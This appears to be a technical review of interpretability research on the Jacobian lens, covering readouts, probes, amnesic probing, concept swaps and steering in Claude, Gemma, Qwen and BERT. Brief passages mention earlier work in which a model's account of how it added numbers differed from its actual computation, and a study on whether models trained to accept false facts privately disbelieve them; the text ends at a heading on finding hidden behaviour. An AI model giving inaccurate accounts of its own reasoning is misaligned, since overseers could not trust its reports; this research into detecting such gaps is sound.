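Searching a lens's readout for a list of words helps little if the model uses a property without being disposed to name it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in British spelling and asked for the next word. The model continued with "colour", so it had taken the dialect into account, but the dialect's name appeared in the Jacobian lens's readout at few or no positions in the passage. When they asked the model to name the dialect, the name appeared at several positions.

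### One passage, two questions

In this paired-question design, only the question before the passage changes, so any difference between the two sets of readouts must come from the question. Attention carries information from the question into the activations for the passage. The researchers counted the positions in the passage where the property's name was among the ten highest-ranked tokens.

Register, tone and grammatical number showed the same pattern as tense. In another passage, the grammar required an adjective and the model supplied "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readouts. When the researchers asked the model for the next word's part of speech, adjective-related tokens appeared at three positions.

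The paper illustrates each property with a single passage, so these results don't show how often the effect occurs. Asking about parts of speech might also raise the scores of grammatical terms in general, which could explain part of the effect. Counting wrong labels, such as "noun", would show how much of the increase is specific to the right answer.

The evidence on line length is stronger because it comes from eleven passages. To break lines at a consistent width, a model must track how many characters each line contains. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model three tasks on each passage, then repeated them with a swap that replaced every number in the forties with one in the sixties. The table shows one passage.

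| Task | Positions with numbers in the readout | Answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | 0 | line break at about the right width | unchanged |
| State the line length | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the line length | more than 20 | F | S |

In the last task, the model needs a number to find the letter but never writes one, and numbers appear at the most positions. The other passages gave similar results. The model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial.

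The unchanged line breaks are weaker evidence than they seem. A swap exchanges the amounts of two directions in an activation, so it has little effect when the activation contains little of either. The model could be storing the count in a form that the vectors for number tokens don't match.

### Automatic and flexible use

Gurnee and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing automatic and flexible uses of information. In routine tasks, such as continuing a text, the model uses information automatically, without going through the J-lens vectors. It needs those vectors for flexible use, such as reporting the information or applying whatever operation a question calls for. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare this distinction to the one between unconscious and conscious processing in people. They also mention earlier work in which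 a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it got the result.

Nanda gives a more mechanical reason in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. One shared direction for a concept is useful when many parts of a model write and read it. If only one part writes the concept and only one other part reads it, the two can use a format that no other part uses. A character count used only to place line breaks could be such a case.

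The researchers tested the distinction on eight passages that never name the language they are written in. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" and "French" at the question's tokens.

| Task | Original answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
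| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | yes | yes |

The language's name appeared in the readouts about equally often in all four tasks. A word can therefore appear in the readout without affecting how the model does the task. However, the swap did not change the tokens of the passage, and a model that continues the passage can take the language directly from them. The test shows that continuation doesn't depend on the J-lens vectors at the question, but those at the passage might still contribute.

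In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position across a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was already likely to output next. They then tested the model on fourteen tasks. Scores on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a given text barely changed. Scores on analogies, translation, summaries and trivia questions fell well below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Scores on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, perhaps because it no longer had to keep intermediate results in its activations.

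The kind of answer each task requires could also explain these results. The tasks the model still did well mostly ask it to choose an option or copy from a text, while those it did worse on ask it to produce something new. A trivia question may need only one step of recall, which the paper elsewhere counts as automatic. The researchers suggest that automatic processing could be defined as whatever works without the J-space, but then it would be true by definition that automatic tasks bypass it. They acknowledge that they can't predict whether a given task will need the J-space.

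### Imagining that JavaScript is Python

Another experiment separates the properties a text has from those the model is told to imagine. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. They also asked it to imagine a present-tense sentence in the past tense, a noun as a verb and a lowercase word in capitals. Each of these four categories had 24 stimuli, plus matching ones that really had the imagined property, such as actual Python code.

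At the tokens of each stimulus, they measured how strongly the Jacobian lens scored words for the property, such as "python". They also applied a probe, computed as the average activation on text with the property minus the average on text without it. They removed the probe's J-space component, using 25 J-lens vectors, so that it measured only information outside the J-space, where most of an activation's variance lies. The table shows how much each measurement changed from the baseline without the instruction, in standard deviations.

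| Change | Words for the property in the lens | Probe without its J-space component |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to imagine the property | up by several | within about 1 |
| Text that really has the property | a clear rise in some categories, little in others | up by 3 to 6 |

A real past-tense sentence raised the tense probe's output by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. The activations therefore encoded the tense, but not in a form the model could say, as in the paired questions.

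The result for the instruction is less surprising because the probes may partly detect the tokens themselves. Real Python contains different tokens from JavaScript, and a capitalised word has different tokens from a lowercase one, but an instruction to imagine something doesn't change the tokens of the text. The experiment shows that the instruction did not make the model process JavaScript as if it were reading Python, but the instruction might have changed other information outside the J-space that these probes don't measure.

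### What a missing word shows

How much a missing word should change someone's mind depends on how often the lens finds the concept when the model is using it:

odds that the model uses it, after = odds before × P(missing, if used) / P(missing, if not used)

Suppose the word for a concept appears in 2% of readouts when the model isn't using that concept. If the lens finds 90% of the concepts in use, a missing word multiplies the odds that the model is using the concept by 0.10/0.98, or about a tenth. If the lens finds only 10%, the factor is 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, and the odds hardly change. When a model is simply continuing a text, the lens's detection rate for properties like dialect and tense seems to be close to zero, so a missing "past" is almost no evidence about whether the model is keeping track of tense.

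A missing word is better evidence for the narrower claim that the model wasn't ready to name the concept at those positions. Even that claim requires checking that the lens can find the word in the same model and kind of text. The paired questions provide this check, because the name appears when the question asks for it. Without it, we can't rule out that the word is missing because it takes several tokens, appears in another language or has effects that cancel in the average.

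*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses the absence of words from lens readouts as evidence. It studies models trained to treat statements inside a special tag in the prompt as true. To test whether these models privately disbelieve false statements, the researchers counted words about falsity in the Jacobian lens's readouts while the model wrote. In the original model, these words were well above their baseline when the fact was false, so the measurement works in at least that model. In the trained models, they were about as rare for false facts as for true ones.

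This comparison is better evidence than a missing word alone, but two explanations remain. The training may have changed what the model treats as true, or it may only have made the model less likely to output "false", while another part of the activation still represents the claim as false.

To estimate a model's uncertainty, *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) computes a score from J-lens vectors for words that express doubt or certainty, then multiplies it by the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. The paper cites evidence that the confidence a model can put into words and the confidence in its probabilities separately predict whether it will decline to answer. A lens for words of doubt could therefore miss uncertainty that is visible in the probabilities.

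### Probes and the opposite error

A probe can detect the tense that the lens leaves out, but it can also detect information that the model never uses. A flexible enough probe may even learn the labels itself instead of reading them from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can only learn them by memorising each word's label.

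| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Both probes identify parts of speech almost perfectly, but the one with a hidden layer learns random labels nearly as well, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Testing on random labels can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity, the gap between its accuracy on real and random labels, was 5.4 points higher on the second.

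*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's label. Even a highly selective probe shows only that the activation contains the information.

To find out whether a model uses the information, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed it:

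1. Train a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech.
2. Remove the directions it uses from every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Let the model predict words from the altered activations.

As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows their results on BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly when its activations were intact.

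| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
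| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find the starts and ends of phrases quite well, but removing this information did not harm the model. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property affected the model. The results for parts of speech are also convincing, because removing random dimensions did much less damage. The result for grammatical relations is unconvincing because BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, and removing any 738 of them ruins the model.

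Information that seems unused in one setting may matter in another. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT had used the phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing the boundary information lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.2 to 0.4.

*Slot Machines*, by Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), gives an example from a newer model. When a story introduces one person after another, the tokens for the second person also contain a copy of the first person's traits, in a separate set of directions. A linear probe can read this copy. The model uses it to compare neighbouring people, for example to say whether their traits conflict, but not to answer direct questions such as "Is anyone in the story tall?". As with tense and dialect, whether the model uses the information depends on the question.

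Other recent studies also find that information can be easy to detect without being important to the model's behaviour. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looked for directions that represent which broader category a word belongs to. In Qwen3 14B, these directions often identified the category reasonably well but gave little control over the model's predictions. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the whole activation could tell tasks apart at every layer of Chameleon-7B, so it did not help identify layer 5, where interventions had their largest effect.

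*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations for the objects influenced the answer even though probes could barely read the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count easily, but those activations no longer influenced the answer.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke down a probe that detects true statements in Gemma-2-9B into the features of a sparse autoencoder. They ranked the features by their importance to the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. Only about 12% of the top features were the same in both rankings. Removing 16 shared features changed 13% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for 16 random features.

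Removing the shared features had the largest effect, as expected, since the researchers chose them partly for their estimated effect on the answer. Removing the features specific to the probe still had more effect than removing random ones, so the model makes some use of them. But a feature's weight in the probe poorly predicted its effect on the model.

### Can the lens read the first third of the layers?

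In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the Jacobian lens returns mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to read what is there.

They place the boundary at a depth of about 38 out of 100. Before it, the lens's scores look random, and the top-ranked token rarely persists from one position to the next. But a lens that didn't work in these layers would give the same results. One of their measurements suggests a problem with the lens, because the early J-lens vectors for the whole vocabulary lie mostly in a few dimensions. These vectors overlap heavily, so the lens would distinguish words poorly whatever the activation contained.

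The Jacobian lens may also work less well in early layers, because it relates each layer directly to the last one, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier work showing that activation statistics differ more the further apart two layers are.

The best evidence for a real boundary doesn't depend on the lens. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and completed them with a blend of two countries' token vectors:

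blend = (1 − α) × vector for country B + α × vector for country A

They increased α from 0 to 1 and measured how far each layer's activation had moved from its value for pure B towards its value for pure A. In early layers, the activation moved roughly in proportion to α. From a depth of about 38, it stayed close to its value for one country until α reached a threshold, then switched sharply to its value for the other. Dehaene and Naccache had called for this kind of test in a draft of their commentary, because the brain shows a similar sudden switch when a person becomes aware of something.

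The results, from 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, show that the model's processing changes near that depth, but not that earlier layers contain nothing that could be put into words. When the input was a single country, its name began to appear in the Jacobian lens's readout after only a few layers. This could just be an echo of the input, but it means the early readouts aren't always empty.

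The main evidence that the Jacobian lens misses concepts comes from the R-lens, which changes how the backward pass handles certain steps. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reports some concepts that the Jacobian lens missed entirely and others that it found only later. At the token "Verona", the R-lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, while the Jacobian lens ranks it below 1,000th. At the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranks "against" first at layer 4, while the Jacobian lens never shows it at that token.

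Probes support the developers' case. The developers trained linear probes to distinguish ten concepts in a category, such as ten athletes, and looked for the first layer where accuracy reached 99%. The R-lens found concepts closer to this layer than the Jacobian lens did, and for landmarks it found them even earlier. But the probes show only that the information is present, and the developers treat this as a crude bound.

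To test whether the model uses these directions, the developers removed the direction for the unspoken middle step on 30 questions. On nearly all models, removing the R-lens's direction reduced accuracy more than removing the Jacobian lens's or the logit lens's. The exceptions were two of the smaller models, when they removed the direction only in the first half of the layers.

The developers conclude that early layers clearly contain something verbalizable. Their examples suggest that these layers probably contain some recognisable concepts, at least in the open models they tested. But the R-lens no longer measures the true average effect on the output, so a word in its readout is weaker evidence that the model is disposed to say it.

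The removal test doesn't show whether the model uses the concept in the first third of its layers, because the test covers the entire first half. In a 64-layer model, that includes about eleven layers beyond the first third. Removing "Japan" from only the first third on the sushi question, with a random direction as a control, would show whether the model uses the concept that early. Adding the "Japan" direction in those layers and asking the model what it is thinking about would test whether it can also say the concept.

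## Testing a reading by swapping one concept for another

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the J-lens vectors for "France" and "China" while the model read such a prompt, and it gave China's capital instead. The same swap made it give China's language and continent when the prompt asked for France's. The prompt still contained the word "France" each time, so the new answers must have come from what the swap changed.

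A readout alone can't show whether later layers use a concept, because it would look the same either way. In the Spanish passages, for instance, "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all four tasks, but swapping it for another concept changed the answer in only two.

A probe can also find a direction that the model does not use. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a probe that detects errors spreading through a model's written reasoning. Pushing activations along the probe's direction changed the error rate no more than pushing them along random directions. The model may still use this information along a different direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests candidate directions for birth year with two prompts, one about someone born in the 1920s and one about someone born in the 1980s. It replaces the component of the first prompt's activation along the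 candidate direction with the second's. If the model uses that direction, the decade it predicts should move towards the 1980s. Probes trained without a penalty on large weights (regularisation) tend to find directions that fail this test.

### Steering, ablation and swaps

The simplest intervention is steering, which adds a multiple of a concept's vector to an activation. Ablation removes whatever the activation contains along that vector. A swap changes two concepts at once. With v_s for the source concept's vector, v_t for the target's, and V for the matrix that has these two vectors as its columns, the formula is

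c = V⁺h

new h = h + V( σ(c) − c )

Multiplying h by V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives c. The entries of c are the amounts of the two vectors that together come closest to h, and σ swaps these two entries.

Suppose "France" has the vector (1, 0), "China" has (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (2, 0.8). Only the "China" vector has a nonzero second number, so the activation contains one unit of "China". That unit also adds 0.6 to the first number, which leaves 1.4 units of "France". The swap changes the amounts of "France" and "China" from (1.4, 1) to (1, 1.4). The last two columns of the table give each vector's inner product with the activation, which is the value a lens ranks.

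| | Amount of France | Amount of China | Activation | Score for France | Score for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.4 | 1 | (2, 0.8) | 2 | 1.84 |
| After the swap | 1 | 1.4 | (1.84, 1.12) | 1.84 | 2 |
| After a swap at double strength | 0.6 | 1.8 | (1.68, 1.44) | 1.68 | 2.16 |

The pseudoinverse is necessary because the vectors overlap. Before the swap, the score for "China" is 1.84, but 0.84 of that comes from the activation's France component, so the scores overstate how much of each concept is present.

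In this example the two vectors span the whole space. In a real model they span one plane among thousands of dimensions, and the swap leaves everything perpendicular to that plane unchanged. But a vector for "Asia" or "Europe" may have a component in that plane, so its score can change too. A swap also removes one concept and adds another, so a successful swap doesn't show whether the removal or the addition caused the effect. For concepts of several tokens, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* therefore tests removal and addition separately.

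The change that a swap makes can also be written as

V( σ(c) − c ) = ( c_s − c_t ) × ( v_t − v_s )

In the example, the change is 0.4 × (−0.4, 0.8), or (−0.16, 0.32). Its size depends on how much more of the source than of the target the activation contains, so a swap does little when the activation contains little of either.

### Country facts and number relations

Gurnee and colleagues tested swaps on countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four concepts and four kinds of question, such as a country's capital or main language. Testing all twelve ordered pairs of concepts on each kind of question gave 48 trials per category and 192 in total. The researchers applied the swap at every token position across a band of intermediate layers, and counted it as successful when the answer for the new concept became the model's most likely output.

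At normal strength, 76 of the 192 swaps succeeded. The rate was 42 of 48 for country facts and 0 of 48 for number relations, with months and animals in between. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, but the new one had often moved up the ranking. This suggests that the change was in the right direction but too small. Doubling the strength raised the total to 101. Countries had only six failures left, so at least 19 of the 25 additional successes came from the other categories. However, a doubled swap is no longer an exchange, because in the toy example it leaves the activation with more China than it originally had France.

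The country result seems to hold beyond Claude. Wang and Reid ran the same kind of test on Qwen3.6-27B, and 42% of 192 swaps succeeded, compared with 40% in the original. On Ouro-2.6B, about 30 of 48 country swaps succeeded.

The zero for numbers is harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps tended to fail when the activation before the swap had low cosine similarity with the source concept's vector. Number words had the lowest similarity and countries the highest. The model may do arithmetic on small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent those numbers along directions that the vectors for number tokens don't match.

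Other results show that number swaps can work. When Claude had to give the first letter of the word for a line's length, replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed its answer from F to S. *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta-tokens* reports a swap in Qwen3.6-27B. Asked for the least common multiple of 27 and 90, the model answers 270, which is their product, 2,430, divided by their greatest common divisor, 9. Swapping the vector for 9 with the one for 3 changed the answer to 810, which is 2,430 divided by 3. This is a single example, but the model would be unlikely to reach 810 by association. The 0 of 48 result therefore applies only to the questions and vectors tested, not to arithmetic in general.

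### How the three lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues removed each lens's vector for an intermediate concept and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. On multihop questions, removing Jacobian-lens (J-lens) vectors caused about twice as much change, measured by KL divergence, as removing logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors. Swapping concepts along J-lens vectors also produced the expected new answer substantially more often, in Claude models of three sizes. The J-lens was only modestly better than the logit lens at finding these concepts in readouts, so its advantage seems larger for interventions than for reading.

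The swap comparison is better evidence than KL divergence because a swap counts only if it produces one particular answer. KL divergence measures any change in the output, including general damage, and the Jacobian lens picks directions for their effect on the output.

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) compared the Jacobian and logit lenses on Gemma-3-4B, an open model with 34 layers. They edited a single activation, at the token for the country or other item being replaced, and added twice as much of the new concept as they removed of the old one. As an upper bound, they copied the entire activation from a prompt that named the new item. The table gives success rates, using the best layer for the J-lens swap.

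| Task | J-lens swap | Random change of the same size | Entire activation copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 73% | 0% | 99% |
| Product to company | 45% | 1% | 95% |
| Word to antonym | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | 1% | 0% | 88% |

At the same layers, logit-lens swaps succeeded for 2% of the country pairs and 16% of the product pairs. The J-lens swaps changed the activation by only 1 to 5% of its length, so their result on the country pairs is unlikely to be due to the size of the change.

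The logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens when the researchers pushed the last token's activation directly towards an answer. Its vectors made the chosen word the top output in at least 90% of cases from layers 6 to 8 onwards, while the Jacobian lens's vectors reached that rate only from layers 22 to 30. The two lenses' vectors for the same word are almost perpendicular at layer 8, with a cosine similarity of 0.06. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the logit lens's vectors suit changing what a token outputs, and the Jacobian lens's suit changing what later tokens read from it.

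### Success that the definition guarantees

A J-lens vector is constructed to make the model more likely to output its word, so some successful interventions confirm only that the researchers calculated the vector correctly. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) measured the vectors' effect on output in 19 models by adding the J-lens vector for each of 300 words about halfway through the layers, at nearly every token position. In 18 of the models, 92 to 100% of the words became the top choice among 1,500 candidates when their vectors were added.

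In the original study, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of an item in a category and then name it. When the category was sports, it answered "Soccer", but after they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" at every token position, it answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps moved the new item from outside the model's ten most likely outputs into the top five on 88% of trials. This test is less informative because a vector that promotes "Rugby" should be able to produce the same result even if the model doesn't use it to choose a sport.

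The researchers therefore asked whether other directions for the same concept work equally well. They recorded the model's activation just before it replied to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. Using 16 J-lens vectors, they split the resulting vector into its J-space component and the remainder. They rescaled both parts to the same length and repeated the swaps with each. Swaps using the J-space component succeeded on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

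Because of the rescaling, this comparison shows which part does more per unit of length, not which does more in the unmodified model. There, the J-space component holds only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance and is about a quarter as long as the remainder. A related experiment partly addresses this. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, injected one of the two parts while it read the message, and asked what it noticed. The J-space component led to correct reports nearly as often as pure J-lens vectors did, while the remainder led to few correct reports, even at several times the strength. This result may depend on the model, since Wang and Reid could not get Qwen3.6-27B to report injected concepts. Even the most successful concept reached only rank 173 among its outputs.

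The remainder's 5% success rate could also have depended on the J-space, if later layers worked out the concept again and wrote it there. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by clamping, or holding the amounts of the relevant J-lens vectors at their original values at every position and layer. The success rate then fell to zero. But clamping probably blocks the report itself, because near the end of the network the J-lens vector for "Rugby" almost coincides with the direction that makes the model output "Rugby". A model that can't increase the amount of that vector will have difficulty producing the word, wherever the concept came from.

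The same test is more convincing on two-hop questions, because the clamped concept isn't the answer. The researchers took 90 questions with an unstated middle step, built a vector for each middle step from other prompts that imply it, and split that vector using 25 J-lens vectors.

| What the researchers swapped | New answer came first |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space component | 61% |
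| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-lens vectors clamped | 6% |

The remainder does much better here than in the naming test, which suggests that the J-space matters less for reasoning than for reports. Most of that effect disappears under the clamp, so the effect seems to pass through J-lens vectors later on. But the 25 vectors for "China" could include some for related words such as "Beijing", in which case the clamp would also hold back part of the answer.

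### Does the swap change the middle step or the answer?

When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, swapping the concept "spider" for "ant" inside the model changes its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps succeeded 54% of the time on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This suggests that the model works out the number of legs from the animal, but a swap could also change the answer directly.

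Nanda considers a version of this objection in which the model has a general direction for "Frenchness". Adding a direction for countries gives France, and adding one for capitals gives Paris. In terms of vectors,

v(Paris) − v(France) ≈ v(Beijing) − v(China)

If the vector for "Paris" is the vector for "France" plus a "capital" direction, subtracting "France" and adding "China" would turn "Paris" into "Beijing" even if the model never derived the capital from the country. This could be true even when one swap changes the capital, the language and the continent, because each question could add its own direction to the same "France" vector. A simpler objection is that the vectors for "France" and "Paris" are similar, so swapping one partly swaps the other.

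Both explanations make a prediction about layers. Rearranging the formula gives

v(China) − v(France) ≈ v(Beijing) − v(Paris)

so swapping the countries and swapping the capitals would change the activation in the same way, and the two swaps should work at the same depth. If "France" were only an imperfect copy of "Paris", swapping the capitals should work at least as well everywhere. Gurnee and colleagues applied both kinds of swap over different ranges of layers. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier (the median) than swapping the answer, and Nanda regards this as good evidence against both explanations. It comes from successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, though. In Nanda's own replication on Qwen, the two kinds of swap worked about equally well on some of the prompts, so on some questions the objection may be right.

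Some of the paper's other experiments are hard to explain by similarity between vectors. In one, the model saw a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, and read that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It had to decide whether to repeat its last choice or switch, and answer with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the readout contained words such as "repeat" or "switch". Exchanging the vectors for these words between the happy and sad versions changed the answer from A to B in one and from B to A in the other. "Switch" has no fixed connection with the letter B, and a series that ends in B would test this.

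Another experiment used sentences that imply a country, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The researchers asked for a country that the sentence was *not* describing, then removed the "France" vector at a depth of 38 to 54. The model became about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake. If the vector only promoted the word, removing it would have made this mistake less likely, as it did at a depth of 75 to 92. Removing another country's vector had a much smaller effect. The model therefore seems to use the vector in the earlier layers to keep track of what it should avoid.

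Whether a swap changes the reasoning or only the wording can also depend on the token position. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma for the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Texas" was readable at "Dallas" and, in later layers, at the last token. Swapping it for "California" at "Dallas" changed the answer to "Sacramento", and swaps like this one succeeded for 92% of pairs. At the last token, swaps succeeded for at most 8%. On the Dallas question, the swap there made the model answer "California", so it put the new word in the output without changing the capital. A map of readouts would not reveal this difference, because it would show "Texas" at both positions.

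A successful swap also doesn't prove that the model normally uses the swapped concept to reach its answer. On questions about cities outside the United States, the capital was readable in Gemma's last token at the same layer as the country or an earlier one in 77% of cases. This suggests that the model had memorised which capital goes with which city. Yet swapping the country at the city's token changed the answer for 98% of pairs. The model can evidently get from the country to the capital, but it may not need that step to answer the question.

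Ablation comes closer to testing what the model needs. When Wang and Reid removed the vector for the concept a question was about, 72% of Qwen3.6-27B's correct answers stayed correct. Removing an unrelated word's vector changed none of them, so the effect is specific to the concept. Most answers stayed correct either because the model could reach them another way or because the ablation left part of the concept in place.

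### Reasons a swap can fail

A failed swap may mean that the model doesn't use the concept, or that the lens vector doesn't match what the model uses. In the antonym task, copying the word's entire activation from another prompt changed Gemma's answer 80% of the time, so the model used something in that activation that the J-lens vectors didn't match. In early layers, the J-lens ranked a country first or second at its own token, but ranked the words in the antonym and translation tasks about 200th. Zahedi and colleagues found that words with more dictionary senses tended to rank lower. "Flat" has 24 senses in the database they used, and its effects on the output probably cancel when the lens averages over contexts.

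Whether a swap works also depends on when it is made. In Gemma, swaps at the country's token stopped working after layer 21 or 22, because information about the country had already passed to later tokens. An early swap can fail because later computation restores the original answer. Wang and Reid applied some swaps only on the second of Ouro's four passes through its layers. In the failed trials, the new answer's median rank fell from 7 at the end of that pass to 44 by the end of the fourth, while the original answer returned to first place.

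The swap test also works only if the model can answer the original question. Without any intervention, Huginn-0125 correctly answered only 44% of the questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, so its 13% success rate with swaps shows little about how it represents those concepts.

Copying a whole activation from a second prompt is a good control for some of these cases. If the copy changes the answer and the swap does not, the lens's vectors are probably at fault. If neither changes the answer, the researchers may have chosen the wrong position or layer, or the model may not use the information there. The second prompt must match the original token by token, which is easy to arrange for countries but much harder for a long conversation.

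### Steering longer text

Replacing the concept "France" with "China" makes the model produce "Beijing", a word the researchers did not insert. When they steer a longer passage, however, the words they count afterwards may be the same ones they promoted or suppressed.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, used steering to test the logit lens, the tuned lens, sparse autoencoders and probes. They strengthened a concept such as "references to Paris" in four models' activations and checked whether the generated text mentioned it. On 210 open-ended prompts, the lenses did best for simple topics. The interventions often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better. These results show that the lenses' directions can control wording, but not that the model had been using them to reason.

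An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues has a similar ambiguity. They asked Claude to narrate its stream of consciousness while they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, at a depth of 38 to 54. The narration stayed fluent but became detached and mechanical, and used far less language about experience. Other changes of the same size had little effect. When nothing was removed, "thinking" was in the top ten at 58% of the layers and positions they checked, and "feeling" at 17%.

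Removing these vectors may have changed how the model represents experience, or it may only have made words like "feeling" less likely. The ablation spares the ten tokens the model is most likely to output next, but a word that is unlikely now can become likely a few tokens later. Small effects can also grow because the model's output becomes part of its input, so one cold sentence makes another more likely. The ablation had the same effect on descriptions of other people's experiences and on stories, though the quality of the stories hardly fell. These results fit a change in style at least as well as a change in how the model represents its own state.

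Nanda raises this objection to steering experiments with sampled text in general, and thinks that banning the relevant words from the output might have much the same effect as the ablation. This control would be easy to run because it doesn't change the activations. If the ban produced equally mechanical narration, the ablation would be weak evidence about what the model represents internally.

### Do J-lens vectors behave like the model's own features?

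Even successful swaps do not establish whether J-lens vectors are the directions the model itself uses. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) presents a test of this that does not depend on the model's output. A model that stores many concepts in overlapping directions has to suppress small amounts of interference between them while still responding to real concepts. It should therefore react more strongly to a push along one of its own feature directions than to an equally large push split between two such directions.

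The test rotates an activation towards a direction, without changing its length, until the effect on a later layer passes a threshold. It then does the same for mixtures of two directions. If x and y are the pushes along the two directions when a mixture reaches the threshold, and x₀ and y₀ are the pushes that each direction needs alone, the researchers fit the exponent p in

(x / x₀)^p + (y / y₀)^p = 1

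With p = 2, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs the same total push as either one alone, so neither direction is special. With p = 2.4, the mixture needs about 6% more push than either one alone. The table gives the average exponents for Gemma-2-9B.

| Kind of direction | Average p |
|---|---|
| Difference between matched prompts, such as "he" and "she" | 2.42 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 |
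| Directions found by searching for large effects on later layers | 2.21 |
| Difference between unrelated prompts | 2.05 |
| Random directions | 2.03 |
| Directions in which activations vary most | 2.03 |

At Nanda's suggestion, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim applied the test to J-lens vectors at layer 36 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B. The vectors behaved like the directions in the bottom half of the table. Directions from matched prompts passed the test in the same model, so the test seems to work there. The researchers now trust the Jacobian lens less, but they also trust their test less because the lens does well in other respects.

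The result has a narrow basis. The test needs pairs of vectors with very little overlap, and the researchers found 100 such pairs among Chinese tokens but only one among English tokens, so they had to relax the standard for English. Vectors for English country names, which swap well in Claude, might behave differently. In a post on *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, the researchers also report that a high exponent appears to be necessary but not sufficient for a feature, because searching for high exponents turned up directions that don't otherwise behave like features.

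A J-lens vector that points only partly along the model's own direction for "France" could fail the feature test and still carry enough of the concept for a swap to change "Paris" to "Beijing". It could fail because the exponent falls towards 2 as a direction rotates away from a true feature. Partial alignment would also help explain why Qwen still gave so many correct answers after an ablation.

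## Looking for hidden behaviour with a lens

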